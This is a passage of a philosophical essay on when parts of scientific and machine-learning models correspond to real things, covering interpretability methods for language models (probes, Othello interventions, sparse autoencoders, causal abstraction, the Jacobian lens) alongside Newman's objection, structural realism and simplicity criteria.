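Philosophers have asked whether we should expect the parts of such a network to correspond to anything in the physical system. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can represent its target. In a model with elementwise representationality, every variable, parameter and relation stands for something in the target. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives the example of a simple physics model whose terms for mass and velocity correspond directly to physical properties. In a model with holistic representationality, only the model as a whole represents aspects of the target.

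Freiesleben and colleagues think that most machine-learning models are holistic, and that attempts to make them elementwise fail because they are designed to spread information over many elements. They recommend querying the whole model instead. For example, we could give an orbit-predicting network the early positions of planets at 1 and 4 times Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, and measure how long its predicted orbits take. If the network predicts well, those times will be close to 1 year and 8 years. We would then have learned that the farther planet takes about eight times as long to orbit, without interpreting any part of the network.

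The experiments fit this distinction only in part. SciNet's latent variables for stiffness and damping each corresponded to a physical quantity, so some individual elements of a network can represent something real if its designers give it few variables and a suitable task. Nobody has claimed this for the thousands of weights in SciNet's encoder and decoder. In the solar-system test, two variables together fixed the angles of Earth and Mars, and in the double-pendulum test, four together roughly fixed the pendulum's state, but we could not interpret these variables individually. Here small groups of variables corresponded to something real, and such groups fall between a single element and the whole model.

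The holistic view also needs to limit what it takes the whole network to represent. The transformer predicts the planets' positions well, and we could use its predictions to study their periods, but it failed to predict forces correctly even after further training on them. Vafa and colleagues had to test each kind of answer against the simulated systems to determine which questions the network can answer.

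Emily Sullivan holds that a model's connection to its target matters more than its inner workings. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argues that scientists need not give up understanding when they turn from simple models to opaque ones. The main obstacle, in her view, is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) writes that, on this view, a model whose link is still uncertain explains only how the phenomenon could come about. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine learning models to highly idealized toy models, which can be useful without much similarity to their targets.

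Sullivan's account works well for the solar-system test. We can say that SciNet's variables correspond to the motions of Earth and Mars because astronomers have other evidence about those motions, and the variables match it. Good predictions would not have been enough to show this, since the long-context and short-context networks both predict well.

But a model's inner workings are harder to set aside than this may suggest. Sullivan herself says we need to know the higher-level features a model relies on, even if we can ignore the details. Those features were hard to find in the orbit-predicting transformer. Vafa and colleagues retrained it on a hundred artificial tasks, Liu and colleagues examined its tokens, and the two groups still disagree about what it had learned. Someone who wants to know why planets move as they do, rather than where they will be, also has to know whether the network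 bases its predictions on a force or an ellipse.

The evidence Sullivan asks for is easiest to get for systems we already understand, where we need it least. For a pendulum or a planet, researchers can compare a latent variable with a known quantity. For the fire, Chen and colleagues had 24 variables and no list of known quantities to compare them with. They could have looked for matches by changing the air supply of a real fire and observing which variables responded, but they had only a video of a holiday fireplace.

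## Features found inside language models

Language models are even harder to interpret than the film of the fire, because they predict text on almost any subject, so nobody can list in advance what their internal activity might stand for. Researchers have nevertheless reported finding representations of game boards, spiders, the Spanish language and Albert Einstein.

A claim that a network represents spiders can mean that we can tell from its activity whether a text is about a spider. It can also mean that the network uses this activity as information about spiders, for example to work out how many legs the animal has. People may also take it to imply that spiders exist. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the others. A network may contain information that we can read but that it never uses. It may also use information about unicorns to answer a question about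 horns, even though unicorns don't exist.

An analysis of a network is itself a model of that network, so it can have surplus structure too. If a method divides the network's activity into 30,000 learned features (directions in the activity that are candidates for meaningful units), some of them may be artefacts of the method. We therefore have to ask whether a feature corresponds to anything in the network before asking whether it corresponds to anything in the world.

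### Reading a quantity with a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called its activity, which a series of layers updates. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. The model uses the last layer's list to calculate its scores for the next token.

The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two numbers. They are (3, 1) and (2, 1) after two past-tense verbs, and (1, 3) and (1, 2) after two present-tense verbs. A probe with weights 1 and -1 subtracts the second number from the first, so its result is positive for the past tense and negative for the present.

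More powerful probes can find more complicated patterns, but they can also memorise the answers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. We give every word in the vocabulary a random label, such as the result of a coin toss, and train the same type of probe to predict the labels. These labels have nothing to do with the network, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If a probe gets 97 per cent right on nouns and verbs but also 95 per cent on the coin tosses, its success with nouns and verbs is weak evidence that the network distinguishes them. Scores of 94 and 60 per cent would be better evidence.

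Control tasks did not settle how powerful a probe should be. Researchers proposed several solutions but never agreed on one, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). If a layer's activity preserves the whole text, some probe can recover anything that follows from the text, however little the network does with it. Even a probe that passes every control shows only that we can read the information, because training a probe doesn't change the network. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information.

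### Changing the board in Othello

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and a move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a straight line. The game starts with four discs on the board, leaving 60 squares to play on, and the network treated each of those squares as a token. It had eight layers, with an activity of 512 numbers at each layer. Li and colleagues trained it on artificial games made up of random legal moves and gave it no information about the rules or the board. The full collection of artificial games contains about 23.8 million, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

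The network learned to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that used only weighted sums did poorly, but probes with an additional nonlinear layer were accurate.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the difference. Weighted sums work well for predicting whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but the first probes were trained to predict whether it was black or white. If we write +1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers equals their product in all four cases. The first probes therefore missed information that was present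 in the activity in a simple form, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation, changed the activity until the probe read a different disc on one square, and let the remaining layers finish. Suppose black is about to move, and three squares in a row contain a black disc, a white disc and nothing. Black may play on the empty square because that move encloses the white disc. If the researchers change the activity so that the probe reads the white disc as black, the move no longer encloses anything on that line, and a network that uses this information should stop predicting the move (unless another line makes it legal). The network's predictions largely matched the altered board, even for positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding or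 subtracting the directions that their simpler probes had found.

This is good evidence that the network used information about the squares. It doesn't show that the network kept an accurate copy of the whole board, and the Othello network that Vafa and colleagues retrained often got the board wrong. A program generated the games, so there was no physical board, and the activity corresponds at most to the position that the moves and rules imply.

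### Rewriting activity as a few directions

Probes find only what researchers think of looking for. Researchers can't get a list of features by examining the numbers in a model's activity one at a time, because one number often responds to several unrelated subjects. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers use to produce a list of candidate features.

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are numbers in the activity. It first calculates a weight for each direction, which can be zero or positive. It then rebuilds the activity as

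activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant,

where the d's are the directions and the f's are their weights. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the weights in order to reduce

(size of the error)² + λ × (sum of the weights).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, which means using few directions. The researcher chooses λ. (Some newer versions simply keep a fixed number of the largest weights.)

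Suppose the activity is (3, 4), there is no constant term, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can rebuild the activity exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so only the penalty distinguishes the two descriptions. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. Training would also reduce the weight from 5 to 4.95, because this lowers the penalty by 0.005 and adds an error of only 0.0025.

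To interpret a direction, researchers look at the texts where its weight is high. If those texts all mention Einstein, the researchers call the direction an Einstein feature. Because a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, researchers often use another language model to write the descriptions.

### Random networks and random seeds

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions show that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked in passages of text were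 the ones that activated the feature.

In many settings, especially for larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where the same word entered the network as different random numbers each time. This suggests that the random networks' features scored well because a random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern, so a feature can respond reliably to that word and receive an accurate description.

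The trained and random networks did differ in their later layers, where features in trained networks tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks usually remained tied to one or a few. The result shows that a clear description of a feature isn't enough evidence that training produced it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every analysis with one of a random network, but they don't conclude that the features of trained networks are worthless.

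Another test trains the autoencoder twice on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting values. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. An algorithm matched the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. The researchers counted a pair as shared if the directions were within about 45 degrees of each other, both for detecting the feature and for rebuilding the activity. Only 42 per cent of the features met this fairly generous standard.

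The figure was 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear descriptions, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. The result depends on the type of autoencoder, though. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older design, and earlier studies that used that design with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2.

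Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict the next token, while each unstable feature contributed little. Groups of unstable features also covered the same regions of activity in different runs but divided them differently, just as two people can describe the same floor with different pairs of axes. The individual features may therefore not be identifiable even when the region they cover is. The program for the double pendulum similarly found a different set of four variables each time it ran.

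### Is Einstein one feature or several?

The size of the dictionary also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting features from a larger one. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". These unmatched features tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

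Larger dictionaries can also combine properties that the network handles separately. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes, and handles colour separately from shape. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and describe the blue square with just one. The penalty favours the second dictionary because it uses fewer features at a time.

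Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 original features as a combination of about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. The Einstein feature, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

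This shows that many features can be divided into parts that make sense to us, but the network may still have a single variable for Einstein. People use a chair as a whole, even though it can be divided into legs, a seat and a back. The second autoencoder also accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions. To learn whether the network uses the Einstein feature as a unit or uses only its parts, we would have to change each of them and see how the network's behaviour changes. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

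### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a method for testing a hypothesis about a whole calculation. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be carrying out and try to match the algorithm's steps to parts of the network's activity. They then make matching changes to the network and the algorithm and compare the results.

In one task that Sutter and colleagues used, the network is given four items and must answer yes if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. For A, A, B, C the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. A natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a second input, D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy the result for that pair into the algorithm's run on A, A, B, C, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer changes to yes.

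Researchers make the corresponding change in the network. They take the part of the activity that, according to the map, records whether the first pair matches, and replace it with its value from the second run. Then they check whether the network's answer also changes to yes. The more often the network and the algorithm agree after such swaps, the better the hypothesis seems to fit.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this test becomes uninformative if the map may be as complicated as we like. They assume that the network solves the task, that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to its layers, that each input produces different activity in every layer, and that suitable activity in any layer can produce any output. Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map under which the network matches it perfectly. Such a map can identify the input from the network's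 activity, calculate the algorithm's intermediate result, and produce new activity that leads to the required output, so the map itself performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Max Newman's 1928 objection concerns a similar freedom in choosing how a structure applies to the world.

The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. On the matching task, a complicated map reached more than 80 per cent agreement with a network that had random parameters and had learned nothing. They then tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the model has to supply "Juana". Two of the Pythia models were too small to learn this task, but complicated maps could still match them to an algorithm that solves it.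 Models of every size matched it perfectly when their parameters were random.

### Which maps should we allow?

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums of the numbers in the network's activity. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps can't match every network to every algorithm. In the larger of the two Pythia models that learned the task, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's progress. This seems to be how a good test should behave. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

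One justification for linear maps comes from the design of the network. Apart from a rescaling, each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the activity, so a later layer can pick up information stored along a direction in one step. A complicated code would need more computation. This is a good reason to try linear maps first, but not to rule out all others, because the layers also perform nonlinear operations, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

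We could also require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, agreement was low. This test rightly rules out a map that has memorised particular names. But the complicated maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, even for random networks, so the result depends on how different the new cases are. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, which for this task requires knowing that the answer should depend on a person's place in the sentence rather than on the name.

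Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether a linear map is appropriate. A program could enforce the restriction to linear maps without any information about the network's subject, but researchers justify it with what they know about how the network works. The condition t ≥ 0 for the woman's ball was similar.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Some of the best evidence that language models use particular internal variables appeared in July 2026. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked how a tiny change in the activity at one layer would affect the final activity, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged the answer over 1,000 passages of text:

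J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer).

Because the activity is a list of numbers, J is a table of numbers. Combining J with the table the model uses to score tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activity that points strongly along the "spider" direction tends to make the model produce the word "spider" now or later.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the model's activity along the spider and ant directions, so that strengths of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. They left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

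On 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers. The animals had to be swapped about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than the numbers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

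One variable can also serve several purposes. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps involving numbers worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its variables for them may not match the directions the lens gives.

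Sutter and colleagues' result is less of a problem here. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the lens from general text, without training it on questions about animals or their legs, so it can't have memorised the right answers. They labelled the direction "spider" because of its effect on the model's output, and tested that label on a different effect, the change in the number of legs the model gave.

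### Readable but unused

The same experiments show that a network may not use the information we can read from it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish without naming the language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. They then swapped the directions for Spanish and French.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
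|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model used the variable to name the language and to answer questions about it, but not to continue the passage. It must have had other information about the language for that task, since it still wrote in Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

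A second experiment split the activity that a probe detects into two parts. For 90 questions with an unstated step, the researchers averaged the model's activity over many texts that implied the same intermediate idea, such as China. A small number of lens directions accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in this average, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens directions later on. So most of the activity that a probe could use to detect China played little direct part in answering these questions, though the model may use it for something else.

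Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these variables with the thoughts people can put into words. The evidence that the model uses the variables doesn't depend on this comparison. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat the lens as a linear approximation to the rest of the network and study its bias. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that Yan and Ding's argument assumes activity follows a bell curve, while real activity contains a few extremely large values. They also warn that an average need not resemble any of the cases it comes from.

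Suppose increasing activity along some direction raises the score for a word by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The network uses this direction in every text, but its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it. Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, change little from one token to the next, and are similar across texts. If a concept doesn't appear in the lens, the model may still use it in a way that depends more on context.

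The lens has other limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, notes that it works only with single tokens and within a certain range of layers. Interventions on other models have also been less convincing. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, concludes that the lens is mainly useful for reading activity, not changing it, but tested only 25 prompts, 18 of them of one type.

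### When a representation is wrong

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that part of a network's activity represents a property of its input. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform a task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition distinguishes a representation, such as a map, from a mere effect, such as a footprint, which can't be wrong about the foot that made it.

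Researchers can use a probe to test whether a network's activity carries a piece of information, and an intervention to test whether the network uses it. They can also change the activity so that it carries the wrong value, and check whether the network makes the mistakes that value would lead to. When researchers swapped Spanish for French in one model's activity, the model made such a mistake and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage.

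*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, so they don't tell us whether the activity represents something in general, and that this makes them less useful for explaining what the network does on other tasks. Harding's caution seems justified despite these limits, because in the Spanish passages the same activity affected the choice of author but not the continuation of the text.

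The other objection concerns misrepresentation. Harding wants correct representations to explain a network's successes and incorrect ones to explain its failures, but a mostly inaccurate representation can also lead to success. For example, we can use a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high to find out which of two rooms is warmer. So we can't conclude that a representation is accurate just because a network performs well. The objection isn't a strong reason to drop the condition, because Harding asks only that misrepresentation be possible.

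Researchers can also test how a model treats false information. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to count how often words related to falsehood appeared while models processed a false statement. In the original model, these words appeared much more often with a false statement than without one. In versions adapted to accept statements placed inside a special tag, they appeared about as often for a false statement as for a true one. If these models also use the statement to answer questions, they meet Harding's conditions for representing a state of affairs that doesn't exist. The lens evidence alone is weaker, because a model could encode that a statement is false along directions whose effects vary too much between texts for the lens to find.

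## Why formal rules fail and what decides instead

To apply Harding's conditions, researchers have to know what a text is about, because otherwise they can't tell a correct representation of it from an incorrect one. The conditions are therefore not a formal rule, which would sort the elements of a model without such knowledge. The cases so far are enough to test six candidate formal rules.

### Six rules and their exceptions

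| Rule | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every solution | The man's ball, which he threw at t = −1 | The woman's ball, which was still in her hand at t = −1 |
| Discard negative or infinite values | The rectangle with a side of −1 metre | The man's ball, since −1 is a negative value |
| Keep only what is invariant | Absolute velocity, which it rejects | The shape of an orbit, which it also rejects under common definitions of symmetry |
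| Keep what prediction cannot do without | Dirac's negative-energy solutions, which physicists need to calculate how electrons scatter light | "Ghost" states, which particle physicists add only to keep their calculations consistent |
| Keep what the data fix uniquely | The rotated pairs of mental abilities, none of which it accepts | The stiffness and damping of the pendulums, which it also rejects |
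| Prefer the simplest model | The theory of positrons without a sea of electrons | The "blue square" feature, which merges a colour and a shape that the network handles separately |

The ghost example comes from Alemañ Berenguer, who calls ghosts a useful fiction in *The ontological burden of mathematics and scientific realism*. He also lists magnetic monopoles and the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts, which are mathematically sound but which nobody has found. Ghosts are the better counterexample because the physicists who use them don't expect to find any, whereas experimenters may yet find a monopole.

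Some rules reject parts of a model that are real and also accept parts that are not. One such rule is to keep only what the data determine uniquely. It rejects the stiffness of a spring, but it accepts the single latent variable that fits the scores in van der Maas and colleagues' simulation of mutualism, even though they put no such variable into the simulation.

Combining the rules would avoid some of these mistakes. For instance, we could keep what is invariant, then use simplicity to choose among the remaining options. But any combination that uses only the equation and the initial data gives the same answer for the woman's ball as for the man's, so we need more information. We might ask whether the world contains anything with the same structure as the element.

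### Any three objects

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can infer only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. If we hear three notes of rising pitch, we can infer that their physical causes also form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that if we know only the world's structure, we know almost nothing about it.

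Suppose a physicist claims that there are three hidden things, and that some relation R holds only from the first to the second and from the second to the third. A cup, a coin and a spoon have exactly this structure if we define R as the relation that holds only from the cup to the coin and from the coin to the spoon.

We could do this with any three objects. They form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation either holds or doesn't hold for each pair. That gives 2⁹ = 512 possible relations, which include every pattern that one relation can form among three things. So we learn only how many hidden things there are from the physicist's claim. The same reasoning works for larger collections and more complicated structures.

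Spearman's general ability, g, is a less artificial example. If the correlations between his six measures fit the model exactly, we can always construct a list of 22 numbers, one for each boy, that correlates with the six scores as the model requires. So "some quantity" with the structure of g certainly exists, if an invented list counts as a quantity. People who argue about g mean something more than such a list, such as a property the boys had before anyone tested them.

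Once the cup, the coin and the spoon have names, we can find a relation between them that isn't just a list of pairs. "Has a name exactly one letter shorter than" holds from the cup to the coin and from the coin to the spoon, and in no other case. This answers the obvious objection that our relation is only a list of pairs and so isn't real. Newman considered that objection and called such relations fictitious. His own example used letters from different alphabets.

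We would then have to exclude this relation as trivial and keep only the important ones. Newman objected that we couldn't tell which relations are important, because we would know only which things each one relates, and in this respect they are all the same. He concluded that we must know directly what at least one relation is, such as the closeness of two unperceived events in space and time. He conceded that this raises the question of why we can't know other things about the hidden world directly.

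Anyone who applies a formal rule faces a problem similar to Russell's. If we ignore what the symbols mean, "pulls on" and "has a shorter name than" can look exactly alike, so we need a judgement that isn't formal to exclude the second relation. Sutter and colleagues found a similar freedom when they allowed maps of any complexity between a network and an algorithm.

### How structural realists reply

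Russell's idea has a modern descendant in structural realism, which the philosopher John Worrall introduced into the current debate in 1989. On this view, we should believe successful theories about the structure of the unobservable world, but not about its nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains that Worrall wanted to respect two arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The other is that scientists have abandoned many theories that once made successful predictions.

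Worrall's main example is light. In the early nineteenth century, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all of space. For light with one direction of polarization, he calculated how strong a wave a glass surface reflects:

reflected wave ÷ incoming wave = sin(i − r) ÷ sin(i + r).

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. If i is 60 degrees and r is 30, as in a dense glass, the ratio is sin 30° ÷ sin 90°, or ½. Maxwell's later theory gives the same equation but treats the wave as a change in electric and magnetic fields. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure.

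Many structural realists express a theory's structure with a Ramsey sentence, which replaces each term for something unobservable with "some property" or "some relation". Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, gives the example of a theory on which a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks if a radium atom decays. Its Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, a Geiger counter clicks. Any two properties that nothing has together, such as being a cup and being a coin, make this sentence true, so it is true whatever radium does.

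In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences in general. As Frigg and Votsis state the result in a 2011 survey, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if some mathematical structure satisfies the theory, matches the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable objects. They warn against the common paraphrase that the sentence is true whenever its observable claims are true and the number of objects is right. The paraphrase is wrong because there may be no single structure that meets all the conditions. Ramsey sentences therefore add something to a theory's observable claims, but only a little. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), the objection is that structural realism based on Ramsey sentences hardly differs from constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory means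 believing only its claims about observable things.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi offer structural realists two ways to avoid this problem. They note that some terms, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things. If we keep those terms, we can no longer satisfy the sentence with arbitrary lists, though Demopoulos denies that this gives it much more content. They also suggest requiring some of the relations to hold as a matter of law. Others would allow only natural properties and relations, which would exclude relations based on the names of cups and coins.

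Smithson doubts that structural realists can use laws or naturalness in this way. To judge that a relation is natural or lawlike, we seem to need the theory's account of what the relation is, and structural realists tell us not to rely on that account. Such judgements have also changed over time. For example, being hot and being green once seemed to be natural properties.

Smithson's preferred reply is that structural realists believe in Fresnel's hidden relations because those relations would explain why his predictions succeeded. The lengths of words explain nothing about light, so they aren't what structural realists believe in. This is a good answer to the charge that structural realism is trivial, but it doesn't show that a formal rule can work, because we have to know what a relation is to judge whether it explains anything. Smithson accepts that structural realists who argue this way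 endorse more than structure.

Other replies try to show that structural knowledge is worth having on its own. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading on which we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, and he considers this knowledge far from trivial. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough*, argues that Newman's conclusion does not undermine structural realism. James Ladyman and Don Ross reject the assumption that a relation is just the list of cases in which it holds. If they are right, Newman's argument doesn't apply to their version of structural realism, but a rule that uses only such lists would leave out part of what a relation is.

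*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes a more impersonal test based on the order of discovery. Other things being equal, we should prefer the original theory to any construction that depends on it. This excludes the relation between names, which we devised only after we knew the structure we wanted. But the order of discovery may not appear in either the equations or the data. The test also relies heavily on its proviso. Heisenberg's theory, which dispensed with the sea, depended on Dirac's hole theory, yet physicists had good reasons to prefer it.

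Stemeroff (2022), in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, raises a different problem for Worrall. Fresnel's equation describes waves at the surface of the glass, but we see light only after a lamp has emitted it and a screen or an eye has absorbed it. To connect the equation with what we see, we also need a theory of how light interacts with matter, and that theory changed. Cauchy developed Fresnel's ideas into a theory that predicted every substance would bend blue light more than red. In 1862 Leroux found that iodine gas bends red light more than blue. Maxwell explained such cases by supposing that atoms have their own frequencies of vibration.

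Stemeroff admits that Worrall may be able to account for this change by claiming only that Fresnel and Maxwell described the same general kind of structure, a transverse wave. But he thinks the problem is worse in quantum theory, where similar equations belong to a very different account of light. This doesn't make the ratio of ½ wrong, but it suggests that we can't tell what an equation describes from the equation alone, even when later physicists keep it.

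### Simplicity and compression

Simplicity looks like a promising basis for a formal rule because we can measure a model's length without knowing what its symbols mean. Ladyman and Ross use a related idea in their account of real patterns. As Smithson summarises it, a pattern is real if it can support predictions and encodes information about the world with a certain efficiency.

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a more exact rule in 1978, the principle of minimum description length. We choose the model that gives the smallest total for

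length of the model + length of the data when encoded using the model,

where we measure both lengths in bits. Suppose we have a million observations of planets. A model without gravity takes 100 bits to state, and one with an inverse-square law takes 200. If the second saves only a hundredth of a bit per observation, it saves 10,000 bits in all, so it easily makes up for being longer.

The length of a model depends on the language we write it in. But a different language might add only a few hundred bits to one of the models, which is far less than 10,000. The principle is therefore a good formal rule for models that make different predictions, and more data make it more reliable.

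Disputes about which parts of a model have real counterparts often involve models that make the same predictions. The data then have the same encoded length under both models, so a rule that prefers the shortest total description can only compare the lengths of the models themselves. Suppose the two models take 200 and 210 bits to write in one language. In another language, with short names for the second model's variables, they might take 215 and 205 bits, which reverses the preference. A million more observations would not change this, because they would add the same length to both totals. The same problem arises when choosing whether to write a model in terms of stiffness and damping or two mixtures of them, because we can define either pair in terms of the other.

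A defender of simplicity can reply that some languages are better because their basic terms correspond to things that matter in the target. That may be true, but somebody has to decide which languages those are before measuring simplicity. We also have to decide what to count. When Dirac took the holes in his hole theory to be protons, the theory needed only one kind of particle but infinitely many electrons.

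### What settled the cases

The tower example depended on the target's history, namely who threw the ball and when. Hubert and Sebens also rely on history, using the state of the early universe to explain why we never see light converge on a charge.

In other cases the important question was where a theory stops being reliable. Cordero, in *Models and representation in functional realism*, describes how physicists give a law such as that of free fall a margin of error and a limited domain in which it applies. For a ball dropped from 20 metres, the formula 5t² for the distance fallen in metres after t seconds is accurate enough. At a height of 6,400 kilometres, about one Earth radius, gravity is only a quarter as strong and the formula is badly wrong, but you can't tell this from the formula alone.

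Runaway electrons and the infinite curvature inside a black hole both appear under conditions where physicists have reason to distrust the theory that predicts them. That reason came mostly from other physics, and sometimes physicists discover such a reason only later. According to Cordero, later physicists narrowed the range of Fresnel's laws when they learned that the optical properties of materials depend partly on the intensity of the light. Nobody in Fresnel's time could have derived that limit from his equations.

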